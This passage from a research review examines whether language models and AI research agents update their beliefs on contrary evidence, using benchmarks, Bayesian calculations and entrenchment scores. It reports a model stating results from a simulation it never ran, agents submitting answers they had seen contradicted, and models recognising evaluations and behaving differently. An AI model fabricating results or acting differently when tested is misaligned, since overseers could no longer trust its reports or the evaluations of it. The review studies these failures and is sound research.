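| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 60 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 48 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 | 18 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | −1 | 31 |

In the chains of rules, when a new fact should have overturned a "yes" answer, GPT-5.1 answered correctly only 3.5 per cent of the time. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the gap in accuracy between facts that support an earlier answer and facts that contradict it could have other causes. A model that always repeated its last answer would do well on supporting facts and fail on contradicting ones, giving a gap near 100 points. A model with a habit of saying yes would show a similar gap. All three are failures to revise, but only confirmation bias involves treating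 evidence differently because it contradicts the earlier answer.

Some models correctly classified evidence as weakening a conclusion but still kept their answer. On the chains of rules, the researchers also asked whether each new fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or made no difference. When the fact counted against a yes, GPT-5-mini classified it correctly 95 per cent of the time but answered correctly about the conclusion itself only 20 per cent of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85 and 15 per cent.

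These pairs of answers can be consistent, because evidence can weaken a claim and still leave it probable, as in the Dunnit case. This possibility is missing from the benchmark, whose rules settle each conclusion outright. A model that interpreted "generally" as "probably" could disagree with the benchmark without contradicting itself. This defence is weaker when the model is told explicitly that the object is an exception.

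Thinking mode almost eliminated Qwen3-32B's gap on the chains of rules. But GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before it answers, had a gap of 67 points. The results also depended on the order of the questions. When the researchers asked about the effect of the new fact before asking about the conclusion, the gap rose from 67 to 82 points for Qwen3-32B without thinking and from −1 to 26 for Gemma-4-MoE.

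### Research agents that leave results unused

Scientific work makes revision harder, because nobody tells the researcher which results matter. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of AI agents on tasks in eight domains. Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying an unknown molecule from its spectra or the layout of a hidden electrical circuit. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B.

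The study reports that agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of traces, the written records of their runs. They revised a refuted belief in 26 per cent of traces and never revised any belief in 71 per cent. These figures appear to come from 626 traces that the researchers analysed in detail, not from all the runs.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated each trace in two passes, reading up to 20 messages at a time. It first labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence and judgements, then added links between them, for example from a test to the evidence it produced, or from evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. Software then searched these diagrams for patterns. Evidence counted as ignored if no link led from it to a later judgement or hypothesis.

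This method can miss updating that an agent does not write down. Claude was told to label only what the text stated explicitly and to leave out anything uncertain, so an agent that dropped a hypothesis without saying so and moved on to a sensible new experiment could appear not to have revised anything. The coding could also miss a link between a result and a conclusion that came many messages later. Three experts checked 25 traces and agreed with about 96 per cent of Claude's coding, but they seem to have judged the labels and links Claude had made, which is a poor way to find the ones it had left out.

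The 68 per cent figure also depends on what counts as evidence. Every tool output counted, including routine ones such as a list of files, and a trace was included in the 68 per cent if even one output went unused. This may be why the rate was higher for procedural tasks (82 per cent) than for tasks that required testing hypotheses (60 per cent). It may also explain why the model that most often left evidence unused also revised its beliefs most often.

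| Share of traces in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left some evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Revised a belief after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

Some traces may have contained no refutation, so the 26 per cent figure does not mean that agents failed to revise when they should have in the other 74 per cent. Comparing the last two rows of the table is more informative, although one trace can count in both. Claude revised after a refutation more often than it left a contradiction unresolved, while GPT-4o did the two about equally often.

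Some of the failures are so clear that it hardly matters how they were coded. One agent proposed a molecule that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the discrepancy and submitted the molecule anyway. Another agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, then guessed at structures without consulting the list.

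Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether agents could recover from another agent's mistakes. They replayed all but the last step or two of a failed run, then let a new agent take over. Success fell to 12 per cent or less on the tasks of identifying molecules and ions in a solution. The new agents may have stuck to the earlier reasoning, or they may have had little left to work with, since the ion task limits the amount of sample.

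### Calculating the right update

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They invented a set of problems called ProteinWorld, in which a model has to identify a fictional protein from laboratory measurements. The model receives the prior probability of each protein, a full statistical description of the proteins and instruments, and all the results so far. It then gives the posterior probability of each protein.

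One of their examples has four equally likely proteins. An instrument measures a property called the Helix-Torsion Index, and the reading is −1.466. For each protein, the index follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and variance σ². The height of the curve at a reading y, called its density, shows how strongly the protein predicts that reading:

density = exp(−(y − μ)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²)

Because the proteins start out equally likely, each one's posterior is its density divided by the sum of all four densities. The last two columns show Gemma-4-31B's answers without and with written reasoning.

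| Protein | Mean | Variance | Density at −1.466 | Correct posterior | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | −0.784 | 0.430 | 0.354 | 96.7% | 64.3% | 96.7% |
| Nebulase | 0.943 | 0.808 | 0.012 | 3.3% | 35.7% | 3.3% |
| Cryovitin | −0.122 | 0.016 | almost 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Thalassogen | 1.227 | 0.209 | almost 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The reading favours Xylocorein over Nebulase by 29 to 1. Without reasoning, the model picked the right protein but answered as if the ratio were less than 2 to 1. With reasoning, it worked through the formula and got the exact answer.

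To see what contrary evidence should do in this example, suppose a second instrument measures another property, the Fold-Elasticity Coefficient, and gives a reading of −0.6 (a value invented for illustration). Given the published means and variances, this reading is about 19 times as probable for Nebulase as for Xylocorein. The odds on Xylocorein therefore fall from 29 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1, and its probability falls from 97 to 60 per cent.

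The main tests used eight proteins and up to six experiments. Without reasoning, all five models gave probabilities far from the correct posteriors. By the end, they gave the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian reasoner that chose its own experiments did. Three of the models could reason in writing, and when they did, their probabilities came close to the correct posteriors. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B identified proteins as well as the ideal reasoner. The three models' remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors or answers they had cut short.

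Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions, identifying an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The game has no outside source for the correct probabilities, so they compared each model's overall judgement with what its own assessments of the individual answers implied. This tests consistency rather than accuracy. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

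A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula and requires a simulation, so reasoning alone was not enough. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run code. It reported results from a simulation it had never run, and gave a protein a probability of 85 per cent when the correct figure was 26 per cent. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and answered 27 per cent.

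### Why the findings differ

Newer models do better on some of these tests, but age does not explain the disagreement. GPT-5.1 is newer than Llama-3.1-70B and had a much larger gap on DERELAB's chains of rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated difficult posteriors almost perfectly when it could run code, but in Wason's task it still proposed more numbers that fit its hypothesis than numbers that conflicted with it. Written reasoning seems to matter more than age, but it improves calculation more reliably than it improves the choice of what to test.

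The studies also measure beliefs differently. ProteinWorld requires a probability for every protein, so a fall from 97 to 60 per cent is visible. DERELAB accepts only yes, no or unknown, so a model whose confidence fell by the same amount might still answer yes. The research agents did not have to state probabilities. Some models that seemed not to update may therefore have done so without it showing in their answers, though this can't explain cases where an agent submits an answer it has just seen contradicted.

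ProteinWorld and DERELAB also differ in whether the model already has a position to give up. Both use invented names, so neither tests beliefs learned in training. In DERELAB, a model's earlier answers remain in the conversation, and revising means contradicting one of them. In ProteinWorld, the model calculates each posterior from the original prior and the complete list of results, so it never has to revise its own previous estimate. The good results there therefore do not show that it would abandon a theory it had spent hours developing.

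The most important difference is probably that a research agent has to recognise when an update is due, as well as calculate it. A ProteinWorld prompt gives the model the possible explanations and the probability of each result under each of them, and the model has to calculate new probabilities. A research agent has to notice that a result bears on its hypothesis, think of alternatives, and estimate how well each would predict the result. It could therefore be excellent at the calculation and still fail to update when it should.

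None of these studies separated the ability to calculate an update from the ability to recognise when one is needed, but a modified ProteinWorld could. The model would name a protein after the first reading and plan further work based on that choice. Readings that contradict the choice would then appear among routine laboratory output, and nobody would ask the model for probabilities. If models that calculate perfectly when asked still kept the wrong protein, they would be failing to recognise when to update.

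### Making agents record their beliefs

One way to make sure an agent considers updating its beliefs is to build that step into its work. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) presents a protocol that keeps a permanent record of an agent's hypotheses. The agent gives each new hypothesis a probability, and can change that probability only by attaching a piece of evidence and explaining the change. It can declare a hypothesis supported only at 80 per cent or above, and refuted only at 20 per cent or below.

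The researchers ran GPT-5.5 three times with this protocol and three times with an ordinary planning system, on a question about which crystal structures certain compounds tend to form. The planning agent spent 83 per cent of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, the agent went straight from evidence to a change of belief 78 per cent of the time.

Much of this difference comes from the design. The protocol prompts for a new probability whenever the agent attaches evidence, whereas the planning agent had nowhere to record one. The zero therefore means only that the planning agent never wrote down a change of belief. Results may still have affected what it did next. Takahara and Mizoguchi also did not report whether the protocol led to more accurate conclusions than ordinary planning.

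The records contain some reversals. On a related question, the agent's confidence in one explanation, based on the behaviour of electrons, started at 50 per cent and fell to 14. The agent replaced it with a revised one at 58 per cent, which later fell to 18. But no hypothesis that started above 70 per cent was refuted. The agent may have been confident only when it had good reason to be, or it may not have tested its favourite ideas hard enough. The agent also judged for itself whether each piece of evidence was trustworthy, so it could follow every rule of the protocol and still dismiss a result that counted against its hypothesis.

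*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes it harder for an agent to do that. The system maintains several competing hypotheses, each written as a causal model, which is a set of equations stating what affects what. It chooses experiments for which the hypotheses predict different results, and records every prediction before running each experiment. It then compares the predictions with the result, identifies what each hypothesis got wrong, and revises the relevant equations. It rejects any revision that fits the new result but conflicts with earlier results.

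In one simulated world, the agent first modelled the force as inversely proportional to distance. This overestimated the force at medium range, so the agent added a term that made it weaken faster. A later revision corrected the remaining errors at short range.

On 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws, GPT-5.5's success rate on a single attempt rose from 7 per cent with a basic agent to 56 per cent with the full system. Removing parts of the system showed which ones most affected how well the agent explained each world.

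| Version of the agent | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 75% |
| Revises its causal models without the structured procedure | 71% |
| Keeps only one hypothesis | 63% |
| Basic agent | 52% |
| Writes its hypotheses as ordinary text | 48% |
| Chooses experiments at random | 47% |

The version that wrote its hypotheses in ordinary language scored slightly below the basic agent. The gains depended on stating hypotheses precisely enough to yield definite predictions, and on choosing experiments that could distinguish between them. Wason's participants failed to choose such experiments when they tried only numbers that fitted their guess.

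These results also qualify the argument by Ríos-García and colleagues that better reasoning would require changes in training. They found in their traces that the software around a model made little difference to its performance, but they compared only two simple designs, neither of which made the agent commit to predictions. Zhao and colleagues improved results greatly without retraining the model.

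The system has so far been tested only in simulations. In a real laboratory, a prediction may fail because of a faulty instrument, so the agent would first have to decide which results justify a revision.

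## How to detect the fault when the right answer is unknown

Tests with known answers can show exactly how much a model should have changed its belief. But people also want help with elections, policies and unsettled science, where nobody can look up the answer. For these questions, researchers look for patterns in how beliefs change that would indicate bad reasoning whatever the truth turned out to be.

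### Changes of mind that nobody should be able to predict

A Bayesian reasoner can never expect, on average, to become more confident. Suppose the detective is 90 per cent sure of Dunnit's guilt and is about to interview a witness who may place him two hundred miles away. As before, the chance of that testimony is 5 per cent if he is guilty and 50 per cent if he is innocent, which makes it 9.5 per cent overall. If she hears it, her probability falls to 47.4 per cent. If she doesn't, it rises to 94.5 per cent. The average, weighted by how likely each outcome is, equals the probability she started with:

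0.095 × 47.4% + 0.905 × 94.5% = 90%

This is the martingale property, which means that the expected posterior equals the prior. If the detective could foresee that the interview would raise her confidence on average, she should have raised it already.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test that needs no answer key. They took a model's belief before and after reasoning on many questions, then fitted a straight line:

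change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. For a Bayesian, it should be zero, apart from chance. A positive slope means that beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, which He et al. call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, the expected change in a belief that starts at 80 per cent is 5 percentage points higher than in one that starts at 30 per cent.

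### Entrenchment in six models

He et al. tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, all now old. The questions came from forecasting sites, from ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions) and from decisions on whether to accept papers for a machine-learning conference. The models either reasoned in a chain of thought or debated a copy of themselves. They were given no special instructions, a prompt to be critical of their first opinion, or a prompt to argue only for it. The six models and three prompting conditions gave 18 setups for each combination of question type and reasoning method.

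GPT-4o acted as judge, reading the reasoning and assigning a probability after each step. Of the 54 chain-of-thought scores, 51 were positive.

| Questions | Mean score, chain of thought | Statistically significant, chain of thought | Statistically significant, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 15 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 17 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 4 of 18 |

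The scores are per step, so the effect can compound. If the slope stayed at 0.103 for ten steps, two beliefs that began 10 percentage points apart would end about 27 points apart.

The mean reported for paper review matches the individual scores only if the three negative scores are counted as positive. With their signs kept, the mean is 0.057. All three came from the prompt that told models to argue only for their existing view, which should have produced the most entrenchment. He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, and 12 of the 18 debate scores in forecasting were negative. But the debate scores were noisier than the chain-of-thought scores, and in paper review their average was higher, at 0.143.

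It is also unclear whose beliefs the score measures. The instructions ask the judge for its own probability, as an independent observer, after each step, so the score may reflect how far the reasoning would shift a reader's beliefs rather than what the model itself believes. Other judges, including two people, broadly agreed with GPT-4o's figures, but they had the same instructions.

In forecasting, setups with scores further from zero were less accurate, as measured by Brier score. Those near zero did slightly better than answering 0.5 to every question, and those around 0.04 did worse. This is a correlation, and whatever makes a model argue one-sidedly may also make it forecast badly. He et al. found no such link in paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are unreliable. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* nevertheless cites the link as holding in both forecasting and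 paper review.

### A cautious start can look like stubbornness

A high score does not always mean that the reasoning went wrong. Suppose a model's quick first answers are too cautious. It gives 0.4 to events that happen 20 per cent of the time, and 0.6 to events that happen 80 per cent of the time. Reasoning then moves these answers to 0.2 and 0.8, which are perfectly calibrated. The changes are −0.2 and +0.2, so the slope is

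(0.2 − (−0.2)) / (0.6 − 0.4) = 2

This score is enormous, but the expected Brier score improved from 0.20 to 0.16. The model violated the martingale property, because a reasoner that knew its first answers were too cautious would have given 0.2 and 0.8 immediately. However, the mistake was in the first answers, and the reasoning corrected it.

Some of the entrenchment that He and colleagues found may be harmless in this way, because the models' updates brought them slightly closer to the right answer on average. But entrenchment was also linked to worse forecasts, which suggests that caution is not the whole explanation. To check, researchers could use similar questions with known outcomes to correct the first answers for caution, then recalculate the slope, which would be zero in the example.

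The score can also miss a failure to update on evidence, because a model whose beliefs never changed, whatever it read, would score exactly zero. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) treats the martingale property as necessary for Bayesian learning, but meeting it is not enough to show that a model learns properly.

Errors in measuring the first belief also lower the score. If the judge rates a first belief too high, the next rating will probably be lower, and the belief will seem to have fallen. If a tenth of the variation in measured first beliefs were random error, a perfect Bayesian would score about −0.1. The positive scores are therefore stronger evidence of a departure from Bayesian updating.

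A more basic limitation is that the study gave the models no new evidence while they were reasoning, so its scores cannot show how a model responds to new evidence against its conclusion.

### Seven ways of not seeking the truth

Entrenchment is only one way reasoning can go wrong. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* lists seven failures and tries to measure each.

| Failure | Measure |
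|---|---|
| Hiding confusion about concepts | Rating by an AI judge that uses debate |
| Putting acceptability before accuracy | The same judge |
| Repeating common wisdom | The same judge |
| Confirmation bias | Martingale Score |
| Latent sycophancy | Whether a user's unexplained opinion makes the model leave out opposing considerations |
| Inconsistent beliefs | Mutual predictability |
| Saying nothing that could be checked | Whether the answer helps another model predict outside information, such as search results |

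The study describes the first six measures as promising. After calibration on three human-rated examples, the AI judge's ratings correlated at about 0.6 with human ratings, though they might become less reliable if developers trained a model to score well on them. In the sycophancy test, when the user supported a false answer that was easy to justify, the model became less likely to mention better but less obvious opposing considerations.

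The last measure failed. Different predictor models disagreed about which answers were useful, and the results did not correlate with a public ranking of chatbots. The disagreement is the more serious problem, because the ranking only reflects what people prefer. The study suggests that accidental connections between words in the answer and words in the search results may have obscured any useful information.

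About half the time, training a model to do better on one measure of truth-seeking made no difference to its results on the others or made them worse. This suggests that truth-seeking is not a single ability. One exception was training on the accuracy of forecasts, which also made them more consistent. Training for consistency did not make forecasts more accurate, which fits the earlier finding that removing contradictions adds no knowledge.

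Making answers more consistent by bootstrapping reduced the tendency to put acceptability before accuracy. Rewarding a model by its Brier score improved its forecasts more than training it to imitate examples did. The reward made the model better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, whereas imitation made calibration worse.

The study also rewarded a model for mentioning the considerations that people had raised, and did not penalise it for adding others or reaching a different conclusion. The model learned to reason at greater length and did much better on other measures, but its judgement did not obviously improve. Adding Brier-score training afterwards worked poorly. The study calls its results preliminary, but they are reason not to treat a good score on any one measure as proof that a model seeks the truth.

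### Separating reliability from fit

A model that favours coherence over truth gives too much weight to evidence that fits its existing beliefs and too little to evidence that doesn't. A direct test would vary how reliable a piece of evidence is and, separately, how well it fits those beliefs.

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. It then receives a report from a source known to be right either 95 or 60 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, which gives a likelihood ratio of 19 to 1 or 1.5 to 1. The last column shows an extreme case of the fault, in which a model treats every report that fits the claim as 95 per cent reliable and every report that conflicts with it as 60 per cent reliable.

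| Report | Correct posterior | Posterior if fit replaces reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Fits, 95% reliable | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Fits, 60% reliable | 85.7% | 98.7% |
| Conflicts, 95% reliable | 17.4% | 72.7% |
| Conflicts, 60% reliable | 72.7% | 72.7% |

Dividing the model's posterior odds by its prior odds gives the weight it placed on the report. That weight should depend on the source's reliability, and should be equally strong whether the report fits or conflicts with the model's existing beliefs. A model that updated too little in all four cases would be slow to learn, but would not be favouring coherence.

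Large revisions in response to evidence do not by themselves show that a model reasons well. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Qwen3 without its thinking mode responded most strongly to evidence but also had the worst Brier score.

The closest published experiment is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy of between 50 and 100 per cent. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The researchers also varied whether the model could see its first answer. They calculated confidence from token probabilities, so they could measure the model's confidence in its first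 answer even when they then hid that answer from it.

The table shows how far Gemma 3 12B's final confidence in its first answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above or below an ideal Bayesian's.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

With its first answer hidden, the model gave too much weight to advice that disagreed with that answer. Its confidence moved 2.6 times as far as it should have, compared with 1.1 times when the advice agreed. An ideal reasoner would switch answers only if the adviser's accuracy was higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched about half the time when it was 77 per cent confident and the adviser was described as 50 per cent accurate, no better than a coin toss.

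The model gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its first answer, which is the opposite of dismissing evidence that doesn't fit. But seeing that answer again made the model much more confident in it, although the answer contained no new information. When the model could see its answer and the advice disagreed, the two errors largely cancelled, and its confidence was only 0.09 too high. Testing only this condition would have made the model look almost rational.

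GPT-4o showed both biases. However, the experiment used quick answers to trivia, and "fit" meant only agreement with one earlier choice. It did not test how well a report fits a network of beliefs a model has built while working on a problem.

### Holding everything else equal

Reports that fit and reports that conflict may also differ in other ways, such as whether they are good or bad news. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) found that evidence of a patient getting worse changed models' risk estimates more than matched evidence of improvement did, by about 20 percentage points when the evidence was strong. If all the conflicting reports in a test were bad news, researchers could mistake this asymmetry for openness to being wrong.

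One solution is to give two copies of the model opposite backgrounds, so that one rates Dunnit as probably guilty and the other as probably innocent. The same report, word for word, then fits one copy's beliefs and conflicts with the other's. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) already pairs strengthening evidence with weakening evidence and varies the source and wording. It notes that an earlier study of source credibility used only evidence for the correct answer.

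The two backgrounds should also be equally strong and take the same form. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why matching the starting probabilities is not enough. One head in two coin tosses and twenty in forty both suggest a 50 per cent chance of heads. But for a Bayesian who began with no view about the coin, one more head raises the first estimate to 60 per cent and the second to only 51.

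Li and colleagues measured the weight of a model's existing belief in terms of new tosses. Across nine models, 64 past tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new ones when the prompt listed the past tosses one by one, and as much as 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. When models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the range was 58 to 67 with either prompt. A model could therefore seem to resist a report because of how the researchers had presented the earlier evidence.

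The source's reliability must also be beyond dispute. If it is uncertain, a conflict with well-supported beliefs is a good reason to trust the source less, as with the instrument that might have been broken. Researchers could state the reliability as a fixed fact, or calculate how much trust the source should lose. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) derives correct answers for such cases, including some where several reports repeat a single observation.

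Descriptions of the source can also cause problems. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, had models guess which of two urns a coloured chip came from, using another participant's report. If 80 per cent of the chips in the first urn are red and 20 per cent in the second, seeing a red chip favours the first urn by 4 to 1. A report of a red chip from someone who is right 80 per cent of the time favours it by only 0.68/0.32, or about 2 to 1.

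The models had to estimate the participant's reliability themselves, and they sometimes treated the report as worthless. In the most unequal case, a model did this 46 per cent of the time when the prompt described the participant as Black and 9 per cent of the time when it described the participant as white. When models did assess the participant, they trusted Black participants slightly more, so an average over those cases would have hidden the problem. A test of coherence should therefore describe sources only by their track record, and count reports a model ignores separately from those it gives less weight.

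### The user, the arithmetic and the test itself

A model might also reject a report because the user disagrees with it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates deference from ordinary updating by asking each question in three versions. The first includes no opinion, the second says that an unnamed person expects a certain outcome, and the third says that the user expects it. The same opinion should not count for more just because the user holds it. In the four-way test, the user should support the model's belief in some runs, oppose it in others and say nothing in the rest.

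Atwell and colleagues also compare each model's posterior with the one implied by its own prior and estimates of how probable the evidence is. This works without an answer key, but it can't detect a model that dismisses evidence by misjudging those probabilities, as the detective would if she treated the alibi as equally likely whether or not the suspect was guilty. The four-way test therefore needs the evidence's reliability to be set from outside the model.

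According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), removing sycophancy could weaken a model's response to evidence, because the two depend on partly overlapping components inside the model. Developers who train a model to resist users' opinions should repeat the test afterwards to check that it still responds to good evidence.

Competence is easier to control for. Before the main test, researchers can give the model the prior and the reliability and ask it to calculate the posterior. Filbry and colleagues found that some models can do much harder calculations almost perfectly when they reason in writing. If a model passes this check but still gives conflicting reports too little weight, poor arithmetic does not explain the error. The benchmark by Sadhu and colleagues includes problems with sources ranked by priority, but its main measure of bias combines these with other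 problems, so it does not separate reliability from fit.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly guessed it was being tested for political sycophancy and asked the evaluators to be honest about it. OpenAI states that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how researchers suppressed internal features connected with fake or suspicious content in Sonnet 4.5. The model then less often mentioned being tested, and it misbehaved more.

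Researchers do not seem to have measured how this awareness affects the Martingale Score or the weighing of advice. A prompt that states a source's accuracy and then gives a contrary report looks very much like a test of bias, so a model that recognises it could appear more open-minded than it is. The obvious control is to run the same four cases twice, once openly and once hidden in routine work, such as a long file of laboratory results from instruments with known error rates.

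*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that models' internal representations of being tested can differ from what they write, so checking whether a model mentions a test is not enough. Researchers with access to the model's internals could also suppress the features that represent being tested and see whether its updates change. They would need to suppress unrelated features for comparison, because suppressing any features may disturb reasoning in general.

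### What a passing system would show

Published experiments therefore cover most parts of the test separately. Kumaran and colleagues vary reliability and agreement together and compare the results with an ideal Bayesian, and other studies control for the user's opinion and for competence. The main gaps are a hidden version of the test and experiments on beliefs that the model has spent a long time developing.

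A system would pass if it weighted reports by their reliability, regardless of whether they fitted its beliefs or which side the user took, and did so in hidden tests as well as open ones. Passing would be good evidence that the system does not protect its beliefs by dismissing conflicting reports. Its conclusions could still be wrong if it started from bad priors. It could also pass without ever looking for contrary evidence, because the test supplies the reports.

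Passing the test in one field would not guarantee passing it in another, either. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* compared different prompts and found that those that improved models' forecasting were no more likely than others to improve their reviews of papers. A developer who wants to rely on a system for medical research should therefore choose medical research reports to hide.
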